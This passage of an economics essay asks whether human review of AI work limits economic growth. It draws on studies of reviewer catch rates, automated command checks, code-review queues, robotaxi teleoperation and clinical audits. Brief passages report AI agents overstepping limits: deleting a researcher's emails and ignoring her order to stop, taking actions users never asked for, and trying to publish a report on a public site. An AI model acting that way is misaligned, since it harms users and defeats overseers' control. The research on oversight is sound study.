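This is the earlier equation for an economy of machines, with β equal to 1. If r is 0.32, computing power has to grow by 23% a year for output to grow by 30%. Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, so output grows at a steady rate. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, a richer economy buys more machines, so the growth in machines speeds up too. An explosion therefore depends on whether extra income can buy chips, power stations and factories fast enough, even when no human task limits growth.

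Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that automation can remove the remaining bottlenecks and make growth explode. According to figures they reproduce, microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004 but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. Specialised AI chips kept improving for longer, but Thompson and colleagues expect them to meet the same physical limits. Scarce materials such as rare earths could also hold back growth. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that, for work computer vision can already do, hiring people will still make economic sense for decades, even if the cost of automation halves every year. Twenty years of halving would cut the cost about a million-fold, so any task still left to people by then must be extraordinarily expensive to automate today.

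They also question whether AI can do all work, even in principle. Computing power can't replace athletes, for example, because people watch sport to see other people struggle and win. But they don't think this would prevent growth, because AI only has to do some set of tasks that lets output grow indefinitely. Factories could be fully automated even if footballers were still human.

Oversight could be either a bottleneck or a supplementary task, in Restrepo's terms. He lists decision making among possible bottlenecks and judicial work among possible supplementary tasks. If a person has to approve every loan, a bank can't make more loans without more approvals, so approval is a bottleneck. If inspectors check 1,000 randomly chosen loans a year, however many the bank makes, their work can stay fixed while lending grows.

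Restrepo's proof covers only work that a machine can do, so it doesn't imply that the economy will automate the bank's approvals. If the law or the bank's customers require a person's approval, no amount of computing power can supply it. Thompson and colleagues' point about athletes doesn't solve this problem. Factories can run without athletes, but a government could require human approval in any industry, including the ones that drive growth.

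### If people insist on approving decisions

Erdil and Besiroglu treat work that requires human supervision like work that AI can't do. Epoch AI likewise says unreliable AI limits the share of tasks worth automating without human oversight. If people keep 25% of tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is about 1/3, output can rise at most eightfold, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this could prevent explosive growth.

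Their formula also shows how long growth could run at 30% a year before human tasks stopped it:

| Share of tasks that people keep | σ = 0.33 | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17 years | 40 years | 69 years |
| 10% | 13 years | 31 years | 53 years |
| 25% | 8 years | 18 years | 32 years |

These figures assume that everyone who loses a job moves into the remaining work, as do the higher figures for checkers in the previous section. If nobody could, the eightfold gain in the bottom-left case would shrink to a doubling, which would take less than three years at 30% annual growth. At the higher values of σ, a lasting requirement for human approval could still allow decades of explosive growth, though not a singularity.

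The share of tasks may be the wrong thing to hold fixed, however, because one approval can cover a $50 refund or a $10 billion factory. If output grows by 30% a year and people make the same number of approvals, the average value at stake in each one rises about 14-fold in ten years and 190-fold in twenty. Directors who now approve individual contracts could instead approve an annual plan and leave the contracts to AI. They would still make the largest decisions, but most of the AI's actions would take effect without anyone's approval. Human approval therefore stops an explosion only if people insist on approving things in roughly as much detail as they do now.

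The effect also depends on which decisions people reserve for themselves. Requiring a person to approve every AI-designed experiment would slow the research feedback directly, while a rule covering only consumer goods and services would let that feedback continue, even if shops and hospitals changed slowly. Erdil and Besiroglu make the related point that human preferences might hold down measured output while chip production, energy use or military strength still grew explosively.

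A country that insisted on detailed approvals would give up more output every year. If two economies started at the same size and one grew by 5% a year while the other grew by 30%, the slower one would be about one-eighth the size of the faster one after a decade. Shulman expects countries that hold back to risk losing power to faster-growing rivals. He therefore wants governments to make agreements before the transition begins, so that they can slow it slightly and keep at least some human oversight.

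Safety concerns could, however, slow deployment. Erdil and Besiroglu note that if AI became dangerous enough to make its own users worse off, each company would have an interest in holding it back, even without an agreement among rivals. Companies would then keep people in charge of more decisions, but only while the AI remained that dangerous.

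## Whether human review catches the errors it is meant to catch

How much a firm loses by dropping review depends on how many faults its reviewers catch. The earlier examples of when review pays for itself assumed reviewers catch half. In studies from 2026, the share of faults people caught ranged from about 5% to 60%, depending on what they were checking and how often it was wrong.

### One dangerous command among many safe ones

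Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. Under manual approval, it asks the user before running a command. In "auto mode", an automated check allows or blocks the command instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a trial with 1,053 professional testers, whom Anthropic paid to do coding work. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what.

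The testers blocked the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, but auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full breakdown:

| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved the command |
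|---|---|---|
| **Auto mode blocked it** | 137 | 800 |
| **Auto mode allowed it** | 6 | 110 |

If a command had needed approval from both auto mode and the testers, the number blocked would have risen only from 937 to 943, because the testers caught just 5% of the commands that auto mode missed.

Anthropic sells the product that did well in this trial. The testers also worked in a test environment rather than on their own code, and programmers may look harder at a command that could delete their own work. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for auto mode, which matters because a check that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones.

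In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That rate doesn't measure how many dangerous commands they let through, because most commands are safe. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they may review plans more carefully than single commands, but they also reject plans for many reasons besides danger.

People did much better in a study of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

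Several factors probably explain the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. More than a third of the requests in Yan's study were overreach, the session was short, and each request described the action in plain language. Some approvals weren't really mistakes, since 30 of the 34 people in this group were happy for the assistant to phone the airport and confirm the flight. But participants in a group that set rules in advance approved 24 of 56 actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

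A third group saw only the ten actions that an AI model had flagged, which included all seven cases of overreach. Participants still approved 46% of the overreach. Blocking all ten actions automatically would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 actions that the user's tasks required. Human review was therefore useful here mainly for letting required actions through.

The earlier formula for the value of a review shows when such approvals are worthwhile. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per request, which would cost 13 cents for a programmer paid $60 an hour. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and the programmer catches 13.6% of these. Approval is then worth asking for if a dangerous command would cost more than about $970. If auto mode is already running, the programmer adds so little that the threshold rises to about $23,000. A mistake on a company's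 live systems can easily cost more than that, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to such systems themselves.

### Harm in real sessions

AI agents acting without approval did damage in 2026. In one case Yan recounts, an agent deleted a safety researcher's emails and ignored her instruction to stop. The question is whether requiring human approval would prevent more of this damage than an automated check would.

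Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious unintended harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

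This is weaker evidence than the trial because users chose their mode rather than being assigned one at random. Those who chose auto mode may have been more experienced or have used it for safer work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions but 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, the same percentages would mean about six seriously harmful sessions under manual approval and seven in auto mode. Still, the comparison counts against the idea that manual approval is obviously safer.

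### Faults in finished code

Programmers also review finished work, which gives them more time and more information. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of review with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a "silent defect", which passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

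Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the required checks, but often in ways that couldn't expose the defect, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed this, because the balance should have been zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but misread it.

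The catch rate rose from 28% in the first round of tasks to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first solutions performed. More of them recognised the defect in the second round, though they checked no more often. Skill seemed to matter too. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

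Another result, from an even smaller sample, suggests that review gets worse as agents get better. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. People may check carefully only after they see something go wrong, which happens less often with a more reliable agent.

The 39% figure is specific to these tasks. Catch rates ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, and participants wouldn't have to deal with the code after reviewing it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that developers begin overseeing agents while configuring them and planning the work. A catch rate measured at final review leaves out the errors they prevent at that earlier stage.

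Better displays may not make reviewers much more accurate. In one experiment in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy barely changed.

### When a person has the final say

A reviewer can also do harm by overruling an AI system that was right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, an arrangement close to supervised AI.

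Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, but on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Where people were better than AI, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone, but where AI was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than AI alone.

One set of experiments shows both patterns:

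| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations across 1,955 results. But in the 171 results that also measured AI alone, they did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. This loss is larger than in 2024, though the margins of error overlap.

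In some cases, people do improve on a model's answers. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people working with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did better than GPT-4o alone, which answered 71% of questions correctly. The paper attributes the improvement to people who actively questioned the model and checked for errors.

As AI improves, it will be better than people at more tasks, and on this evidence a human veto will lower average accuracy in more of them. But average accuracy weights every error equally. A bank might accept wrongly refusing a few more loans if a human reviewer stopped one ruinous loan. The meta-analyses don't show whether people are good at catching the errors that matter most.

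### Judgments that people still make better

People still seem to judge better than AI models where no quick test can reveal the right answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores were well apart. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher and 50% for a coin toss. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

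With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so a small improvement between models wouldn't show up. On 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The test also measures agreement with researchers, not whether the research would succeed, so a model with better judgment than the researchers would lose marks when it disagreed with them.

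Human judgment can be useful even when it isn't better overall, as long as people and AI make different mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compares human judges with several AI models. In one set of tasks, people refused 48 unsafe requests that Anthropic's Sonnet model accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. People were also overcautious, refusing 15 safe requests that Sonnet accepted. In a test of spotting deception, Sonnet labeled 31 honest samples as deceptive that people had judged correctly, but it caught four deceptive samples that people had missed.

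This differs greatly from Anthropic's trial, in which auto mode made 937 catches and people added six. A likely reason is that the judges were focused on whether something was safe or honest, while the testers were trying to get on with their coding. If so, a firm would benefit more from assigning a few people to judge difficult cases than from sending approval requests to everyone.

AI work still has faults for reviewers to find. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on its own work and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

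### Errors that AI workers and AI checkers share

Replacing human reviewers with AI works less well if the reviewing AI misses the same errors as the AI doing the work. Anthropic's trial provides little evidence on this, because the dangerous commands were planted and weren't Claude's own mistakes. Anthropic also describes a few real cases. In one, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode stopped it. These cases show that auto mode can catch Claude's own errors, but they don't show how often it does.

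AI agents that work as a team often fail to correct each other's errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. In 31% of the runs, an agent or tool flagged a problem, but the agents' later actions did not remove the error.

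These figures make AI checking look weaker than it is, because the sample leaves out every run in which agents caught an error and went on to succeed. Claude also did the analysis, and it may have its own blind spots. The agents had mostly overlooked evidence they already had, which is a different problem from being unable to recognise the error. Wang and colleagues find that most of the errors could be caught by separate judges that read the unused evidence, and by checks that compare the agents' beliefs with the outside world.

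None of these studies measured how much a checker from another developer would reduce the overlap in errors. Vaccaro and colleagues used a model from a different family to audit the agents in their analysis, but they warn that such models may still make similar errors.

### Reviewers who stop doing the work

Catalini and colleagues' theory of shrinking expertise predicts that people will become worse at checking work as they do less of it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make a stronger claim in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, that "oversight degrades the overseer." They build on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued that automation leaves operators out of practice for the rare moments when they have to take over. They also cite studies that link long use of AI or other automation to fading skills, less critical thinking and reduced vigilance. In one study, people who wrote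 essays with an AI model showed weaker brain connectivity.

Mitchell and colleagues argue a position and report no new measurements. A change in brain activity during essay writing is also very different from a fall in the number of faults a code reviewer catches.

Some of the evidence that commentators cite for lost skill is evidence of other problems. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* mentions flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors about 55% of the time when an automated system was wrong, although they had the information to catch the problem. These were trained pilots who trusted the system too much, which a reviewer can do from the first day. Lost skill can't explain the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's trial, because people don't forget how to program within a session. Tiredness or habit is a more likely cause, and a break might reverse the fall.

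In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers caught 57% of silent defects, while beginners caught 17%. This gap is the best hint of how much lost skill could matter, but it compares different people at one time. It doesn't show that reviewers' skills decline to a beginner's level, or how long that would take. One person they interviewed before the experiment said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI generated everything. Vaccaro and colleagues say that their results don't settle how working with AI affects people's skills over time.

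One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. The coding study gives the objection some support, since people got better at catching defects between rounds of a single session, once they had seen their results.

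Mitchell and colleagues recommend that firms rotate reviewers, have them regularly do the work without AI, and plant known errors to test whether reviewers catch them. Planted errors would also provide the missing evidence, because a firm could track each reviewer's catch rate over months or years. But a reviewer who spends one day a week working without AI has a fifth less time for review. Ignoring the value of the work done that day, the practice is worthwhile only if the reviewer's catch rate would otherwise fall by more than a fifth.

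## How much human review slows AI work today

Human review can delay AI work until a person is free to look at it, and it takes time that person could have spent on something else. Both effects are now visible in software. In driving, a person supervising a self-driving car causes no delay but can do little else. In medicine, the time review takes depends on how many of the AI's cases a doctor has to look at again.

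### Approving an agent's actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how much freedom people gave Claude in late 2025 and early 2026. It uses two sources. The first is sessions of Claude Code, which show work from start to finish but are nearly all programming. The second is a sample of almost a million single actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude, which covers more kinds of work but shows each action in isolation.

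Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by its user. But the longest stretches grew quickly. In late September 2025, the longest 0.1% lasted at least about 25 minutes, and by early January that threshold was over 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. The rise was steady across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them.

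New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of stretches of work compared with 5% for beginners. Many had therefore moved from approving actions to watching and stepping in. Part of the difference between the groups may arise because people who distrust an agent are less likely to keep using it for 750 sessions.

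Among agents built by other companies, a person appeared to be involved in 73% of actions. This is an upper limit, because the model that classified the actions sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The figure also includes much more than approval. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, perhaps because approving each of hundreds of steps is impractical.

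In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans. Many users had already stopped approving commands one at a time. Anthropic reports that by June, about half had written rules allowing certain commands to run without approval, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

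*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. At customer companies that have adopted auto mode, its users also ship about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a team usually reviews before merging them into the main version.

The formula for the repair job shows how interruptions can become nine times rarer while the number of pull requests rises by only 25%. If approvals take up a fifth of the time needed to produce a pull request, removing them all allows 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times as many pull requests. So even if auto mode caused the whole increase, approvals had been taking up only about 20% of the time, and making interruptions rarer still would add very little.

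Auto mode may have caused only part of the increase. Anthropic doesn't explain how it made the comparison, and the programmers who chose auto mode may already have been the most productive ones. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that early adopters of AI coding tools at one software company were producing nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than other developers even before they adopted the tools. Anthropic could get a better estimate from its own data, because it changed the default for Team customers on 14 August but left it unchanged for Enterprise customers at first. It could compare how much each group's output rose.

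The gain may also be much larger for some kinds of work than others. Vorwerck describes a programmer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, who started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and left three pull requests for him to read in the morning. With manual approval, it would have stopped the first time it needed permission and waited for him to wake up. Nuro is one of the customers Anthropic chose to feature, so its experience may not be typical.

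People at these companies still check the AI's work by hand where a mistake would be harmful or embarrassing. An engineer at Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, verifies every action Claude takes on live systems. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let Claude send messages to other people without his approval.

### Waiting for code review

Auto mode removes approvals while the agent is working, but someone may still have to read the finished code. He and colleagues measured what happened to this final check at one company when AI greatly increased the amount of code, following 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests merged per engineer within a year. The company roughly reached this goal in the tenth month, when AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests.

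| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of people reviewing, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

These figures imply that the number of pull requests no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The number with a reviewer's comment grew only about 1.7-fold, barely faster than the number of reviewers. If the company had required comments on 39% of pull requests, and reviewers had commented on no more pull requests than they did, it could have handled only 1.7 times its original volume instead of 3.1 times.

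That is a rough estimate of the slowdown that careful human review would have caused at the company. It is probably too high, because developers could have spent less time producing code and more time reviewing it. A reviewer can also read code carefully without leaving a comment. But the company let AI do more of the reviewing rather than wait for human reviewers to catch up, and late in the period it began approving some pull requests automatically.

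Human review still caused some delay. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other pull requests of the same size by the same developer in the same month. The company didn't have to reverse a larger share of its merged changes, which suggests the lighter review caused no sudden drop in quality. That measure would miss undiscovered security flaws and code that will be hard to maintain.

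Reviewers at a larger company report similar pressure. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 of its developers in July and August 2026. Of those who were already working before AI began writing code, 56% said it had become harder to keep up with reviews, and 22% said it had become easier. In the same group, 42% said pressure to review quickly had grown, and 13% said it had eased. Only 9% of the people invited took part, and those who were struggling may have been more likely to respond.

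The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review, or 15–25% of a 40-hour week. If AI made all their other work instant but each change still needed as much review, these developers could produce at most four to seven times as much as they do now.

AI review hasn't clearly solved the problem. In the survey, 68% of people who used AI for reviewing said it made them faster, but AI users found it no easier to keep up than people who didn't use it. Newman and colleagues suggest that developers turn to AI because they have too much to review, which would hide any benefit in this comparison.

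Two companies that sell tools for tracking programmers' work also report that waits for review have grown, though by very different amounts. Among customers of one, Larridin, the median wait for a first human review rose from 1.0 to 1.5 hours between April and September 2026, while the share of merged pull requests with AI involvement rose from 35% to 62%.

Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) covers 22,000 developers and compares each team's quarters of lowest and highest AI use. When AI use was highest, the median wait for a first review was 2.6 times as long, and the median time in review was 5.4 times as long. The number of pull requests merged with no review by a person or an AI was 31% higher. Work also slowed down outside review. The average time a task spent in progress more than tripled, while the average time in review tripled. The quarters of highest AI use were probably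 the most recent ones, so other changes at these companies may explain part of these increases.

Public projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, show a different pattern. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that pull requests (proposed code changes) written by agents merged several times faster than those written by people. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for pull requests written by people. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that agents' pull requests merged sooner, though the difference was small.

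The speed of pull requests on GitHub may be a poor measure of how long it takes to get a second opinion. For 40% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. For 22% of pull requests written by people, only the author examined the code. Agarwal and colleagues found that independent review looked more common for agents' work than for human work if they counted the developer who requested the code as a reviewer, and less common if they counted that developer as the author.

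The results probably conflict because long queues form where a team requires a second person to read the code, but not where the person who ran the agent can accept its work. AI can therefore put a great deal of pressure on reviewers without slowing software development much, if companies are willing to relax the requirement for a second reader.

### Cars with and without a driver

In a car with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the software steers and brakes while the driver watches the road, ready to take over. Despite the product's name, this is autonomous AI under constant oversight, not supervised AI in the sense used here, because the car doesn't wait for the driver to approve each turn. The oversight doesn't slow the car down, but it takes up the driver's attention for the whole journey, so a taxi company that used such cars would need as many drivers as before.

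Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis. It had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro (2026), *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It operated in 15 American metropolitan areas and was preparing to enter about a dozen more, as well as several other countries (Herger (2026), *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). In one week that month, it was adding nearly 250 square miles to its service in five cities (Lambert (2026), *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

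Driverless taxis still need some human help. Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, notes that Waymo needs teleoperators, who assist cars from a distance, as well as more vehicles. This resembles the software firm whose agent calls a programmer only when it runs into trouble. The saving depends on how many cars one person can look after. Suppose that this person costs $25 an hour and that each car costs $15 an hour to run apart from labour:

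| Cars per person | Labour cost per car per hour | Total cost per car per hour | People on duty for 20,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25.00 | $40.00 | 20,000 |
| 5 | $5.00 | $20.00 | 4,000 |
| 20 | $1.25 | $16.25 | 1,000 |
| 100 | $0.25 | $15.25 | 200 |

Raising the number of cars per human helper from one to 20 cuts the total cost by 59%, but going from 20 to 100 cuts it by only another 6%. A rival with no human helpers would have costs less than 2% below those of a company with one helper for every 100 cars. On these assumptions, a taxi company can keep some human oversight without losing much business to a competitor that has none.

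The number of cars one person can oversee depends on how often the cars need help. If each car needs an average of one minute of help per hour, a person overseeing 20 cars is busy a third of the time, and a person overseeing 50 is busy 83% of the time. If requests come at random and some take much longer than others, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of half a minute with 20 cars but five minutes with 50, which is a long time for a car to block a junction. Sharing requests among a large team would shorten the waits, as would more reliable cars. If each car needed only 12 seconds of help per hour, one person could oversee 100 cars and be busy only a third of the time.

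Once one person can look after many cars, other costs matter more than staffing. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, its busiest month there, but its cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Carrying passengers for three quarters of those miles instead of half would cut the cost per paid mile by a third, while removing the remaining staff in the example with 20 cars per person would save only 8%.

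Waymo's growth also depends on the supply of vehicles and the money to buy them. Because its cars don't need drivers, the cars themselves are the scarce input. Waymo plans to spend part of $5 billion in new debt on its fleet. Going from 4,000 to 20,000 cars in 14 months means adding about 12% a month, far faster than most businesses grow but much slower than a software company can copy a program.

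### Scans and patient records

Radiologists have become more numerous despite Hinton's prediction. How much time AI saves them depends on whether it replaces their reading of a scan or only makes it faster. As an illustration, suppose that reading scans takes up 40% of a radiologist's time:

| What the AI does | Extra patients each radiologist can handle |
|---|---|
| Cuts the time to read each scan by 20%, with a radiologist checking them all | 9% |
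| Reports on half of the scans without a radiologist | 25% |
| Reports on all of the scans without a radiologist | 67% |

Even if AI read every scan without human help, 60% of radiologists' work would remain. If cheaper and faster scans led doctors to order two thirds more of them, and the remaining work grew in proportion, hospitals would need as many radiologists as before.

Hospitals can also save time without giving up supervision. In many European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. If AI replaced one of them, human reading would fall by about half, and a radiologist would still see every scan. The saving would be smaller if the AI and the radiologist often disagreed, since someone would have to settle those cases.

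AI's medical ability is well ahead of what such arrangements use. In a study that Microsoft published in October 2026, its system MAI-DxO diagnosed simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. It was right in 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for general physicians who had reference materials. In more typical emergency cases, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the physicians. These results measure ability in simulated cases, so they don't show how much human review slows AI in hospitals.

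Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, estimated how much human review AI would need to reach a given level of reliability in clinical audits, which are checks of past patient records. They tested 16 AI systems on 750 of these audits. For example, one audit checks whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The AI gives an answer and a confidence level. A clinician reviews the low-confidence answers, and the rest are accepted automatically.

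GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate when they worked alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, however, GPT-5.4 needed a clinician to review 39.2% of its audits, while Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6%, probably because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong.

Most of this review goes into finding the errors. Sonnet 5 gets about 275 of every 1,000 audits wrong, and 35 of those must be corrected to reach 76% accuracy. If its 35 least confident answers were all wrong and clinicians never made mistakes, 35 reviews would be enough, rather than 296. Part of the gap comes from the method, which requires statistical evidence that a system meets the target and assumes how accurate clinicians are instead of measuring it. Even so, an AI system that got better at recognising its own errors could need much less review without becoming more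 accurate.

A target of 76% would be too low for many medical decisions, and a higher one would require more review. A hospital that wanted nearly perfect audits would probably have to check most of them until the AI improved.

### Slow checks and unreliable AI

People check AI's work mainly because it makes mistakes, so some of the delay from human review is ultimately caused by unreliable AI. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed the builders of 86 agent systems that were in use or on trial. In 68% of these systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Human judgment was also the most common way to check whether agents' work was correct, used by 74% of the 31 people who answered that question.

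The builders blamed these limits more on the technology than on rules. When they ranked their challenges, 38% put technical performance, which includes reliability, first, compared with 17% for compliance with rules and 3% for governance. In interviews, teams said they deliberately limited what agents could do to keep them reliable. Many would therefore probably relax their checks as agents improved. The survey dates from 2025, and agents can now finish much longer tasks, so some teams may already have done so.

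Waiting for a person also matters less when the work isn't urgent. Two thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond. In the interviews, builders said agents that took minutes were still ten times faster than people doing the same work. Waiting another ten minutes for approval would hardly matter if the job used to take a day.

A simple example can separate the two causes of delay. Suppose an agent takes one hour to do a job. The result waits 1.5 hours for a reviewer, as at Larridin's customers, and the review takes half an hour. If the agent has made a mistake, the reviewer always notices and the agent starts again. The alternative is an automatic check that is instant and just as accurate. The average time to get a correct result is then:

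| | Instant automatic check | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent never fails** | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| **The agent fails 30% of the time** | 1.4 hours | 4.3 hours |

Review alone adds two hours, and mistakes alone add about 26 minutes. Together they add 3.3 hours, because every failed attempt leads to another wait for review. In this example, replacing the reviewer saves more than twice as much time as making the agent perfect.

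When jobs get longer, making the agent more reliable can save more time than speeding up review. If the agent needs seven hours and everything else stays the same, the average time with human review is 12.9 hours. An agent that made no mistakes would cut this by 3.9 hours, while instant review would cut it by 2.9. Larger jobs will usually take longer to review too, but reliability becomes more important whenever the agent's working time grows faster than review time.

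On long jobs, a human check can save time. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the error typically occurred 18% of the way through and did not show until another 67% of the run had passed. In a seven-hour run with the same pattern, the agent would go wrong after about 75 minutes and continue for nearly five more hours before the error showed. A person who checked the work after two hours might catch the error and save most of that time.

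In one of the failures they describe, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague where to find some code. It sent the question to the wrong person, then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for an answer. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing done. Removing human checks would not have made the agent any faster, because it wasn't waiting for approval.

Other delays occur because people haven't said clearly what they want. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of stops. Another 13% were to clarify vague or incomplete requests, and 11% were to get approval or confirmation. A better model could predict what the user wants more often, and users could give fuller instructions at the start. But when the choice between two equally sound designs is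 a matter of taste, even a perfectly reliable agent may have to wait for an answer.

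## How far slow-improving work has held back growth in the past

Human review of AI's work is too new to show up in national growth figures, but other slow-improving work has lowered American productivity growth by a fraction of a percentage point a year since the 1940s. It is unclear how far this record applies to AI, because AI might speed up the slow work itself.

### Baumol's prediction

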